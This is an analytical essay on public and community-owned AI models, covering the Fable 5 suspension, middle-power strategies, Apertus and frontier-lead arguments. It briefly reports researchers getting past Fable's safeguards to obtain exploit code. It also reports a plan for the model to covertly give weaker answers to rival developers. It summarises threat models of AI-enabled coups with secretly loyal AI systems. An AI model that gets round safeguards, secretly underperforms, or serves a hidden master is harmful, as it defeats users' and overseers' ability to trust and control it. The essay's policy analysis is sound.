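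The suspension followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then ran the same tasks on weaker models. Several, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is right, weaker models could already do the task that prompted the suspension, though not necessarily Fable's hardest work.

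Customers kept Anthropic's other models, so most could carry on as before. A model on their own machines would have mattered much more if the US government had suspended every American model. They could still have translated letters and searched documents with it, but they would have struggled with the longest programming tasks. An open-weight model on rented American servers would offer less protection, since the government could give orders to the cloud company too. Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government tells it to suspend its cloud services in Europe.

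The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. The hospital in the example would lose about 5 units if it went without a frontier model for that long, and the community model would save it about 2 of those. Its share of a standby service costs 6 units a year, so it would need to lose access for about 55 days a year to break even, assuming losses build up evenly. A hospital that cannot go three weeks without writing discharge letters would be willing to pay more for a fallback.

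### Hidden limits on building rival models

Anthropic had already restricted Fable 5 in another way, which affected few people but is directly relevant to anyone trying to build an alternative. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original wording from the system card, the technical document Anthropic published with the model. If users asked for help developing frontier language models, such as writing software for a large training run or designing AI chips, Fable would give them a weaker answer without telling them. Anthropic proposed to do this by altering the users' instructions or the model's internal workings.

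*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. That figure is a poor measure of their importance, because very few people train such models. Anthropic imposed the limits because it might otherwise speed up developers whose systems were as dangerous as its own but had weaker safeguards. Nathan Lambert, who had recently led work on open models at Ai2, wrote that he could no longer trust the model in his own field. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own research, which would increase its lead.

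Anthropic apologised the day after the release and stopped hiding the restriction, but kept it in place. According to the revised *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's apps now pass these requests to an older Opus model and tell the user. Developers who connect their own software receive a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over.

A team building a community model could therefore still use Opus or an open-weight model to help clean data, write tests and do much of its programming. But it would lose the best available help with the difficult engineering of large training runs, where better advice might shorten its lag. It is unclear whether Anthropic's filters would treat a project two years behind as "frontier" development. An open-weight model at least can't be secretly made worse, because its users can keep the same copy and retest it.

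### A pooled model one or two steps behind

Governments without a frontier developer disagree about how to protect themselves. Before the June suspension, Garicano and Saa-Requejo proposed in *Three theses on AI value capture* that a coalition of middle powers (fairly wealthy countries outside the US and China) pay for a shared open-weight model that would stay one or two "tiers" behind the frontier. They wanted the model to keep the market competitive and give the coalition a fallback if a government rationed access or one company tried to lock customers in.

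The plan rests on three claims about where the money in AI will go. The first is that AI developers will struggle to keep customers, who can switch easily, so competition will pass most of the gains to users. The second is that chip suppliers will keep much more power than developers, because chip production is the bottleneck. The third is that most organisations are held back by their own procedures, data and internal politics, so a slightly better model adds little. On this view, middle powers can prosper by using AI well, as long as no company or government gains control of the model market.

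Garicano and Saa-Requejo judge the model affordable but give no budget. They point out that private investment in AI in 2025 was $286 billion in the United States and only $12.4 billion in China, yet Chinese developers were close behind American ones. The Chinese figure excludes state money, so it probably understates the cost of following the frontier.

Their model would also have to compete with free ones such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. While companies keep publishing weights that good, the plan is mainly useful as insurance in case they stop. But the plan depends on the chip suppliers whose power Garicano and Saa-Requejo emphasise, and on the governments that control those suppliers.

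The US government tightened that control in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen models. The programme can keep the Qwen weights it has already downloaded, but the US government can now refuse licences for new chips to train their successors.

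### Secured imports, or a $500 billion frontier project

Anton Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that most middle powers should buy frontier AI, because they lack the capital, chips and revenue to build it. He wants governments to negotiate national agreements with developers to protect local companies as well as public bodies. Ordinary business contracts give customers little say over prices or which models remain available.

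The agreements would have to deal with threats of different severity. If a supplier raises its prices, a country can switch to another, provided its software works with several models. If the supplier diverts scarce computing capacity to its own training runs or domestic customers, contracts with data centres in several countries help. For a complete cut-off, Leicht recommends secure domestic computers for sensitive work and a developer behind the frontier, such as France's Mistral, as a joint fallback for European allies.

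The suspension of Fable led Leicht (2026) to consider, in *The Moonshot*, what to do if no agreement with Washington can be trusted and frontier AI determines economic and military strength. He concludes that a coalition would then need its own frontier model, at an estimated cost of about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and their data centres | 275–300 |
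| Payments to keep voters and industries on side | 80 |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Temporary computing capacity | 25 |
| Energy and electricity grids | 13 |
| Use of foreign AI agents in the first 18 months | 3 |

These items total $486 billion to $511 billion. Leicht calls them informed guesses, and a few don't quite match his assumptions. For example, he allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers paid $5 million to $8 million a year, who would cost less than $5 billion over four years. The chips affect the total far more, and he admits his figures for them could be far off.

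Even with the money, Leicht thinks the project would need about two years from launch to deploy a frontier model if things went well. The United States could stop it earlier by blocking chip exports, so he proposes that the coalition threaten to respond by withholding the machines and materials needed to make American chips. He doubts that governments will agree to any of this, and says readers may take the essay as a plan or as proof that the plan is hopeless.

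He also argues that a cheaper trailing model would be no substitute. In his view, if the US withholds frontier models that are decisive, second-best AI won't protect anyone, and if access stays open, countries can import the better models and don't need one of their own. But this leaves out partial or temporary restrictions, such as the suspension that prompted his essay, which lasted 18 days, covered two models and left older ones available. A trailing model is most useful in these cases, and Leicht himself assumes that such a model has some value when he suggests Mistral as a fallback.

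His argument against projects that trail the frontier is stronger when they are expensive. A follower usually learns by studying the leader's public models and using them as programming assistants. If the best models are available only inside a company or to the US government, both become harder, and the follower may fall further behind however much it spends.

### Buying leverage instead

A country can also try to deter others from cutting off its access by gaining leverage over them. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), which draws on a workshop held five days after the suspension, describes countries seeking this leverage through scarce minerals, cheap energy, valuable local data or a large market. The Netherlands and Germany are in a stronger position than most because ASML and Zeiss supply equipment that chipmakers need. Leicht wants importers to use such positions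 and negotiate together.

One clear advantage of this approach over a trailing model is that it might secure access to the frontier itself. It would have helped an excluded government ask for Mythos in April, when no other model was an adequate substitute. The Stanford memo also reports wide distrust of American promises, and a promise is easier to believe if the United States would lose something by breaking it.

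But a threat to withhold supplies may work only once, because the other side will then look for new suppliers. Many countries also have nothing comparable to withhold. The memo cites Brazil's energy as something the United States wants, yet five months later the US government added Brazil to its chip-licensing list. American-owned data centres there are exempt, so Brazil may still be able to trade energy for investment, but that would not give its own developers chips.

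### How much work needs the frontier

Garicano and Saa-Requejo illustrate their case for "good enough" AI with a tax authority looking for fraud. Existing models can compare declarations and pick out anomalies. The slow part comes afterwards, because officials must legally justify every adverse decision and taxpayers can appeal. They also cite American hospitals, where the government spent $27 billion on digital records starting in 2009, yet doctors still spend about half their day filling them in.

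These examples make it plausible that many public services could manage with an older model, though better AI might also help with the slow part, for instance by preparing the legal justification. More importantly, the tax authority has opponents, and tax advisers with this year's model might find schemes that the authority's year-old model misses. Leicht also expects governments to face a large number of AI-written filings and legal challenges.

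Whether a model behind the frontier is good enough depends partly on whether anyone is competing with the user. Defending a network gets harder when other people acquire better AI, and so does selling software against a rival with a better coding agent, but translating a letter does not. A model behind the frontier is probably good enough for most tasks, including much everyday public-service work, but for a smaller share of the tasks where being refused frontier access would do serious damage. According to the Stanford memo, countries have often not worked out which of their uses need frontier AI.

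### Whether a coalition would hold

The pooled model and the frontier project would strain a coalition differently. Governments could free-ride on an open-weight model, but a member that left couldn't take the published weights away from the rest.

A frontier project could limit access to countries that contribute. This would give countries a better reason to pay, but it would also give the United States more reason to break up the group. Leicht imagines Washington offering Britain data centres and an exemption from export controls, and doubts that Britain would refuse. He thinks South Korea and Japan would also be unreliable members. He thinks the group would likely start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and he would make members commit money and computers that they could not withdraw.

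The Stanford memo raises the same worry about any independent "third stack" of models and hardware, since Washington could treat it as a security threat and offer its members separate deals. A modest model that trails the frontier would probably attract less pressure because it poses less of a threat. It would also need fewer members, so its coalition seems more likely to last.

### Whether a fallback helps to win access

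A fallback makes a refusal less painful and therefore less useful as a threat. It can also weaken the security argument for refusing. Anthropic defended Fable partly by showing that other models could already do what had alarmed the government. It could argue this because rivals had caught up on those tasks, and no one could have said the same about Mythos's best work in April. Even so, the government lifted the controls only after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time.

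A fallback can also put a country at a disadvantage. A supplier short of chips might first ration access for the customers who can best cope without it. Leicht warns that governments with a national AI developer may put off negotiating imports, or make officials and companies use an inferior product to keep the developer in business. And a country that trains its own model may face Anthropic's restrictions on helping rivals or American limits on chips.

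Most of these dangers come from trying to build a competitor. A hospital that runs an open-weight model alongside its frontier subscription breaks no terms and doesn't threaten any developer's lead, so having the fallback should leave it no worse off. But if a coalition is openly trying to reach the frontier, building a fallback could provoke the refusal it was meant to guard against.

### State-led projects and community ownership

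All three strategies leave the decisions to governments. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's model comes closest to community ownership, because its weights would be open by default and anyone could keep using them after a political quarrel. But the coalition's governments would choose what to train and when to stop, and the proposal includes no vote for users. The model would count as community-owned only if the public body in charge answered to the people it served.

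Leicht's frontier project is much further from community ownership. A small group of founders would run it like a private company, senior officials would represent the participating governments, and the states could later sell part of it to investors. The coalition might also have to push its own companies to use the project's models. Its members would no longer depend on Washington for access, but a clinic in Lisbon would still need someone else's permission to use the models.

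The project, which is intended to free countries from American control, could also take resources from existing public AI. Leicht proposes that it start quickly by taking over government-owned supercomputers that researchers now use. Apertus, one of the few community-owned models, depends on one such machine, Alps, and Switzerland is among the countries he would invite to cooperate. If Switzerland handed over Alps, Apertus could lose the compute needed to train its successor.

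Communities need states for some of this work, such as negotiating export licences or threatening to withhold chipmaking machines. But a hospital cooperative can buy its own computers, keep several open-weight models on them and let its members decide which services to protect first if a supplier disappears. It could start before the next suspension, without waiting for a treaty.

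## What trailing AI provides as public infrastructure

A hospital cooperative that keeps open-weight models ready for an emergency can also use them on ordinary days. Many supporters of public AI base their case mainly on this everyday use. They describe AI as infrastructure, meaning a shared input, such as roads or water pipes, that many activities depend on and that people can use on terms they know in advance.

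Infrastructure has to be dependable and good enough, but it rarely has to be the best in the world. A road carries as many lorries as before when a neighbouring country builds a faster one, and a migration office's translation model works as well as before when a better model is released. But public ownership doesn't help the office if the translations were never good enough or the service keeps breaking down.

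### Benefits that do not depend on rank

Companies already give away basic chatbots, so a free public one gives few additional people access to AI. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, reply that access doesn't give people control over a service, because a company can withdraw or change a free service whenever it likes. A public service is more dependable only if it keeps running and keeps to its terms.

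Public developers have a clearer advantage in minority languages. Swissinfo reports that about 40% of Apertus's training data is in languages other than English, compared with an estimated 10% for other current models. The data includes Romansh and Swiss German dialects. Swedish researchers trained GPT-SW3 because ChatGPT performed poorly in Nordic languages. This advantage shrinks as commercial models cover more languages, but speakers still have no say in whether a company keeps supporting theirs.

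Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster owned by five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, shows what a small community can do with one language. In 2018, about 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours of Māori speech for it in ten days, the journalist Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022. Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition, which it uses for transcription and in an app that helps learners with pronunciation. Neither use requires a system that can write software or answer medical questions. Nvidia, whose chips Te Hiku uses, put the system's accuracy at 92% in 2024. Te Hiku keeps the recordings closed, and anyone who wants to use them must show that their project will benefit Māori people.

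Public bodies also need to check past decisions. Suppose an office uses a model to help decide a benefit claim, and the claimant appeals two years later. If the office has kept the weights, settings and documents, an auditor can run the case again. With a closed model, the supplier may have retired that version. Any open-weight model allows this rerun, and a fully open one also lets the auditor examine the training data. The auditor still can't fully explain why the model gave a particular answer, and openness doesn't remove a model's faults. *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) reported that Apertus reproduces biases already present in large commercial systems.

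Apertus is not yet good enough for some public uses. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested it in ZüriCityGPT, a search tool that answers residents' questions. Liip cares most about whether the available sources support every part of an answer, and Apertus 1.5 still lagged behind commercial models on this. The agency has not used it for clients. However, when the tool gave a wrong figure for Zurich's population, the error came from the search software, which had failed to pick the latest source. A frontier model might have made the same mistake.

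Independent researchers gain from openness even when the model is old. AI Singapore chose Apertus for one version of its SEA-LION models because it needed to know exactly what data the base model was trained on. EPFL researchers used Apertus for MeditronFO, a framework for building medical models. But researchers can't use a model two years behind the newest systems to study abilities that only those systems have.

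Training a model also leaves a country with people who know how to do it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, concludes that developing Apertus built valuable local expertise and made Switzerland less dependent on foreign models, but did not give it full sovereignty over AI. People with this expertise can help a government judge a supplier's claims, unless they leave to work for the supplier.

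### Who runs and pays for Apertus

The Swiss National AI Institute, founded by ETH Zurich and EPFL, runs the initiative behind Apertus. According to EPFL, funding comes from the ETH Domain, the group of federal universities and research institutes, and from industry partnerships and donations. Swisscom, a telecommunications company majority-owned by the Swiss state, is a strategic partner.

Most of the support comes as chip time, and academics are best placed to get it. The initiative planned to award 10 to 20 million hours in 2026 through competitive calls. Applications for large grants must include a key participant from the ETH Domain, but for small grants that person can come from another Swiss academic institution. A canton or hospital therefore can't apply alone. Apertus uses a significant share of the public computing, and Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, acknowledges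 that people disagree about the allocation.

They also disagree about the money. SwissCommunity, a magazine for Swiss people abroad, quotes a critic complaining that the institutes had spent ten million francs on "a modern art performance" while tripling fees for foreign students. Maxime Derian, a French AI specialist, replied that early American and Chinese models had also been poor, and that Apertus would be useful within two to three years.

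Swiss voters can influence such spending through parliament. Netzwoche's *Nationalrat will eine souveräne Schweizer KI-Infrastruktur* (2026) reports that in March both chambers backed a motion, which the federal government had opposed, instructing it to build sovereign digital infrastructure with partners. Parliament can therefore set the general direction, but it is a slow route for individual users, such as a translator in Ticino, who need a fault in the model fixed.

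### Who serves Apertus and who uses it

The institutes publish Apertus, and other organisations do most of the work of turning it into a service.

| Service | Operator | Computers | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation in Ticino | The canton's computing centre | Its own data centre | Cantonal staff, starting with about 100 |
| Academic service | The national supercomputing centre | Its own | Swiss academics |
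| News tools | Bajour, a news outlet in Basel | Local machines | Its journalists |
| Euria, an AI assistant | Infomaniak, a Swiss company | Its own, in Switzerland | Its customers |
| Public AI Inference Utility | Public AI, a nonprofit | Amazon's cloud and partners' machines | Anyone |

Ticino's translation tool is the best-documented public service. Cantonal employees could already use DeepL, an online translator, but sometimes had to remove personal details by hand first. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* reports that a local company, Artificialy, trained the smaller Apertus model further on translations, which raised its score in the company's own tests from 90% to 94%. The larger Apertus scored 92% and Meta's Llama Scout 91.4%, apparently without the extra training. The results suggest that a small model can do this job, but they don't show that Apertus does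 it better than another model would with the same training. Artificialy's tool had previously used Mixtral, a French open-weight model. The canton switched partly because it could find out what data Apertus was trained on.

Bajour uses Apertus to prepare local political news and to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. EPFL says Bajour's journalists can trace a politician's positions over time and find contradictions that would otherwise take days to uncover. Bajour is also making the tools available to other news organisations. This is a modest check on political power, and it doesn't depend on Apertus being the best model available.

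Adoption figures for Apertus are encouraging but hard to interpret. A year after launch, it had more than four million downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Lavrovsky knew of at least 70 outside deployments and over a hundred derived versions, and there may be more, since users don't have to report them. But downloads can overstate use, because one person can download a model many times or never run it.

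As a rough comparison, Tan and colleagues report that in May 2025 one small Llama model had about 6 million downloads a month, while a small OLMo model had 29,000. Apertus averaged roughly 330,000 a month in its first year, which is about 11 times the OLMo figure but only an eighteenth of the Llama figure.

### Why the Swiss parliament got other models

In September 2026 the Swiss parliament approved a one-year trial of its own AI assistant, PIA, costing up to 150,000 francs. Some members had been uploading confidential committee papers to ChatGPT and Claude. Swisscom runs PIA and stores all its data in Switzerland, and nobody trains models on what users type. *Welche Sprachmodelle stecken hinter der neuen "KI" für das Bundesparlament?* (Fichter, 2026) reports that parliament's staff, when asked which models PIA used, named Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and a model from Mistral, but not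 Apertus.

Swisscom had made a similar choice for its business customers. Swisscom's *AI Assistant* (2026) announced a service built on several open models and promised to add Apertus later. The federal government's experimental assistant used Meta's Llama in March 2025, before Apertus existed, according to C4DT's *Bundesrat experimentiert mit eigener KI* (2025).

PIA provides much of what people want from public infrastructure, even though it doesn't use a publicly owned model. Parliament knows where its papers are, and Swisscom can replace one model with another. Apertus would add known training data and a developer that answers to Swiss institutions. Parliament's staff gave Fichter no reason for leaving out Apertus, but its weakness on complex tasks is a plausible one.

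The trial also shows how rank can matter indirectly, because a public service that competes with free frontier chatbots has to be good enough for its users to choose it. Fichter wonders whether members will use PIA or go back to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If they find PIA disappointing, they may keep uploading confidential papers to those chatbots, even though PIA is adequate for the job.

### How near the frontier public AI should be

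Supporters disagree about how good a public model has to be. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, proposes keeping at least one fully open "capstone" model available, with abilities approaching those of the best proprietary systems, alongside a range of smaller specialised models. Governments would pay for open-source development, public computing and skilled staff to support these models.

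An article on OECD.AI, the AI policy website of a group of mostly rich countries, summarizes the white paper and is also titled *Public AI*. Like the white paper, it calls for public models "as close as possible to the frontier", but it also recommends that governments try to reduce dependence and create public value instead of building infrastructure to compete with commercial systems. The two positions are compatible if the capstone model is meant for others to build on and nobody judges it by its market share.

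The two goals still imply very different budgets. A government that wants adequate translation can stop spending once the translation is adequate, but one that wants to stay near the frontier has to spend more whenever the leading companies do, even if it never competes for customers. Apertus launched about two years behind the frontier, which falls well short of the white paper's standard. Imanol Schlag's aim of giving others a trustworthy base to build on is closer to the article's emphasis on public value.

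Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposes the more ambitious version for research in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. His research commons would have frontier-scale compute, access to state-of-the-art models, and money from governments, philanthropists and companies. He was reacting partly to Anthropic's hidden limits on helping people build rival models. He accepts that advanced AI could help attackers build biological weapons, but argues that this is a reason to let more researchers outside a few companies study it.

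Konwinski concedes that the commons would not match the largest laboratories' budgets, but hopes that having less money would lead its researchers to ideas those laboratories overlook. His precedent is the internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open to everyone. Anyone could adopt a protocol at little cost, whereas he puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions, which weakens the comparison. A commons behind the frontier could still train independent researchers and publish methods, but it could study the newest dangers only if companies gave it access to their models.

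### What it takes to run a published model

Tan and colleagues think supporters focus too much on training. They call published weights "inert" until somebody supplies computers, an interface, further training and maintenance. They compare open models to a library where the books are free but nobody can find one without hiring a private guide. They want public money to fund running and improving models as well as creating them, and they want institutions answerable to the public to be in charge. Tan founded Public AI, the nonprofit that offers such a service, so he has a stake in the argument.

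Tan and colleagues argue for public hosting, even though companies already host open models cheaply, because hosts and developers can change their terms or withdraw. This is less worrying for a popular model such as DeepSeek-V3, which sixteen companies offered through one service, because customers could move to another host. The argument is stronger for a model with few paying customers, which may have no commercial host at all. Even popular programs for running models did not support Apertus's design until a few weeks before its release.

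Public AI filled this gap with help from the industry whose power public AI is supposed to reduce. Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues describe the system in *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel*. Requests for Apertus go to Amazon data centres in Zurich, where the smaller model runs on Intel processors and the larger one on specialised AI chips. Amazon software also checks users' identities, stores their data and blocks prohibited topics. The service has had thousands of users a day, according to this account, which Amazon published to attract customers.

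Keeping the data in Zurich makes it subject to Swiss law, but the US government could still give Amazon orders. Losing Amazon would not necessarily end the service, but Public AI would have to replace Amazon's software and find more capacity. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* lists partners in at least five countries, including the public supercomputing centres of Switzerland and Australia. Ticino's translation tool could keep running unchanged because it is hosted in the canton's own building.

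Public AI set aside 115,000 chip-hours for Apertus in its first month, the equivalent of about 160 chips running continuously. The Alps supercomputer has more than 10,000 chips, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*, so Apertus would have needed less than 2% of them. Switzerland therefore had enough computing capacity to serve that month's users itself, but it lacked an organisation ready to run a public service on those machines at short notice. Metagov says Public AI's grants came from Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation. A hospital would want more secure funding than these grants before relying on the service.

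Scattered hosting also makes a model harder to improve. Commercial developers learn from what their users ask and which answers they reject, but with an open model, that information stays with many separate hosts. A partial remedy came in September 2026, when the Swiss privacy company Proton agreed to pass on voluntary feedback from users of its assistant Lumo, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

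### Whether public bodies can match industry's staff and systems

Glenn Lockwood, who works on AI infrastructure in industry after a career in government supercomputing, doubts that public bodies can build AI well. His *A critique of the call for public AI* responds to a 2024 proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator for the US government to build its own AI infrastructure, data and models. His main worry is staffing. He argues that the government would have to pay leading specialists more than the US president earns, and that they would still face slow decisions and weak rewards for good work.

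He also doubts that public computers are reliable enough. He thinks government supercomputers are far less resilient than commercial ones and could stand idle whenever Congress failed to pass a budget. He challenges a government laboratory to train a trillion-parameter model to completion on one of the world's ten fastest machines.

Apertus partly meets that challenge. The Swiss team trained its 70-billion-parameter model to completion on a public supercomputer, but the model was about a fourteenth of the size Lockwood had in mind. The team came from universities, where people often accept lower pay for the freedom to publish. The project shows that public institutions can assemble the staff for one large model, but not that they can keep a team at the frontier. The departures from Ai2 suggest that even a well-funded nonprofit can lose its leaders.

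Tan and colleagues point to GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope as evidence that public institutions can build advanced technology. Lockwood responds to such examples that governments innovate where companies see no profit, whereas AI is already profitable. If he is right, a Romansh language model or a public archive of training data would be a sensible public project, but a rival to the best coding agent would not.

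Lockwood also does not object to public infrastructure as such. He praises American science agencies that build national computers through contractors and contribute to shared software. Ticino's arrangement, with a public data centre, a university model and a private company to adapt it, is much closer to what he recommends than to the plan he attacks.

### Whether openness helps the largest companies

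In their *Nature* article, Widder, West and Whittaker accept that openness can make AI easier to inspect, reuse and extend, but they argue that it does not by itself spread power and can even benefit the largest companies. Outside developers improve those companies' tools without pay and learn to build in ways that suit the companies' products. The article's examples include PyTorch, the widely used AI software that Meta created.

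Tan and colleagues share this concern. Volunteers' tests, datasets and training methods often help companies that keep their own models closed. They admit that public spending on running models could have a similar effect, since cheaper access to Meta's open models would benefit Meta and other companies that sell products built on them. Amazon also gains customers when a public model runs on its cloud.

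The OECD.AI article *Public AI* includes a principle of reciprocity, under which those who benefit from public resources should follow the same rules of governance. Apertus's licence contains no such condition, so a company can use the model and give nothing back. Adding one might protect the project from exploitation, but it could put off the small companies and agencies its developers want to attract.

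A laboratory two years ahead of Apertus probably learns little from the finished model, though it may value the multilingual data. Ticino still has its translation tool whatever the laboratory takes. The objection therefore only slightly weakens the case for Apertus as infrastructure, but it is much more serious for anyone who expects openness to make the largest companies less powerful.

### What ten times the funding would change

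More money could largely remove the dependence on commercial clouds. Public AI's computing allocation for its launch month would cost about $230,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so a public body with ten times the budget could run a service that size on its own machines and pay engineers to keep it working overnight. It could also fund less visible software that determines whether answers are useful, such as Liip's search component.

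Dependence on chipmakers would probably increase. Ten training runs the size of the first Apertus would take 60 million chip-hours, about two thirds of what 10,000 chips can provide in a year. Other researchers also use Alps, which runs on Nvidia chips, so the initiative would have to buy more. Sieker and colleagues describe Spain's Alia as fully autonomous public AI because its data, models and computers are public, but its supercomputer also relies on Nvidia chips. The OECD.AI article acknowledges that some dependence on chip and cloud companies is unavoidable. If a supplier refused further sales, chips already in a public data centre would keep working, so the risk is mainly to the next machine and the next model.

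More money would solve only part of the staffing problem. It could raise salaries, but it wouldn't speed up the slow decisions Lockwood complains about, and it might slow them further by adding committees. Larger budgets also attract more political attention. A programme that depends on an annual vote could lose all its funding at once, whereas an endowment or long-term membership dues would give it time to plan.

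Some limits on quality would also remain. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore says a truly open developer probably can't use some data, which reduces performance. A richer project could buy licences for more text, but publishers who sell access seldom let buyers share it. The developers would then have to choose between a better model and one whose training data anyone can examine.

Companies could take even more from a better-funded project, because it would publish better models and methods. That might be acceptable if hospitals and schools gained as well, but the largest companies would still be free to use everything the project published.

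Current AI, an international partnership that began at a summit in Paris in 2025, says it is raising $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to proprietary AI. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* describes the partnership's first product, an experimental chatbot. Current AI and its contributors built it in seven weeks from open-source parts, using Apertus instead of training a new model. Users can see how much energy a conversation has used and delete all their data with one click, features that would be just as useful on a frontier model.

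## Contests in which being first decides the outcome

A hospital that uses AI to translate a leaflet needs a model that translates well, and it doesn't matter if someone else has a better one. This use depends on absolute capability, or how well the model does the job. Defending the hospital's computer network also depends partly on relative capability, or how its model compares with the attackers', so the network may become less safe if attackers get a better model. People who think trailing models can't check power are usually thinking of contests like this one.

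### The objection

Stated in full, their argument is as follows.

1. Some of the gravest kinds of power go to whoever wins a contest, such as a war, a cyberattack or an attempt to seize a government.
2. Relative capability decides these contests, so a side with a model that was excellent last year can still lose.
3. Whoever holds the frontier can turn a temporary lead into lasting control.
4. Community-owned AI trails the frontier.
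5. Community-owned AI therefore cannot stop the holder of the frontier from taking lasting control.

The second premise is too strong. Money, numbers, legal authority and the choice of where to fight also affect who wins a contest, and a good lock can keep out a burglar who is cleverer than the householder.

The third premise could be true in two ways. The leader may keep extending its advantage because being ahead speeds up its progress. Or the leader may use a brief advantage to win something that outlasts it, such as command of an army, so that a rival that catches up six months later is too late.

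### Why the largest investors get there first

AI can become cheaper for everyone while the same few developers keep reaching new abilities first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a simple model. They write a system's performance as

*p* = *f*(*i*),

where *i* is the money a developer spends on training compute and *f* is compute efficiency, which converts that money into performance. Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so *f* rises over time. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021.

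When *f* rises, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. The largest investors also benefit from the performance effect, so they stay ahead.

Suppose a model able to break into well-defended networks costs $1 billion to train, and that cost falls tenfold every year. A company with $1 billion can train one now. A public body with $100 million has to wait a year, and a university group with $10 million two years. By then, the company can use its $1 billion to train a model that would have cost $100 billion at the start.

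This simple version assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that people use only the models they train. Pilz and colleagues relax each assumption. The gap widens because the largest investors have raised their spending fastest and keep some of their best methods secret. Published weights narrow it, since a cooperative that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro benefits from Moonshot's spending for free. Money and chips alone also don't determine how capable a model is, since Apertus took slightly more compute to train than Kimi K2.5 and is much weaker.

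The gap matters less where performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing from further progress and everyone else can catch up. Translating a routine leaflet is probably close to such a ceiling. At the other extreme, Pilz and colleagues mention financial trading and court cases, where a small advantage over an opponent can bring a very large reward. A trader who is slightly faster than everyone else gets the trade, and the others get nothing.

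### How a lead could become lasting control

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the most detailed account of how a small group could use AI to seize a state. They think leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are most likely to try, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy. Nobody has staged one, so they reason from what advanced AI would make possible.

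*AI-enabled coups* starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to run the government, and both can refuse. AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could remove this obstacle.

One route is open loyalty. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. Another is secret loyalty, in which a system appears to serve an institution but serves one person, and inspectors have difficulty detecting it. The third is exclusive access. A few senior people in a company or government could have sole use of superhuman abilities in weapons development, planning, persuasion and hacking, and use them to build power until they can stage a coup.

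Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

Davidson and colleagues distinguish concentration of power between AI projects from concentration within them. Competitors can reduce the first, but they have no direct influence over which executives inside the leading company can use its best system, or what those executives tell it to do.

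A community model that trails the frontier could still be useful as one of several independently developed models. If a country ran its courts, tax office and power grid on models from three developers, one of them public, a secret loyalty in one company's model would reach only part of the state. The public model would need to do its own job well enough but wouldn't need to match the other two. It would offer less protection if its developers had built it on a company's weights, because hidden behaviour might survive the adaptation. A fully open model such as Apertus has an advantage here, though reading the training data isn't enough to rule out hidden behaviour.

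### What one generation of models meant in a cyber test

Cyber security is the contest with the best evidence, because testers can stage attacks on simulated networks and count how many succeed. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, the hardest such network the UK institute has built. Earlier networks contained a weak path for models to find, but AISI put none in Zero Energy and followed many of the usual defensive practices. It spent five months on the network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps.

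Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to its successor would have taken an attacker from never getting in to getting in every time. The change since spring is just as abrupt. AISI reported that in April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI network, The Last Ones, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts.

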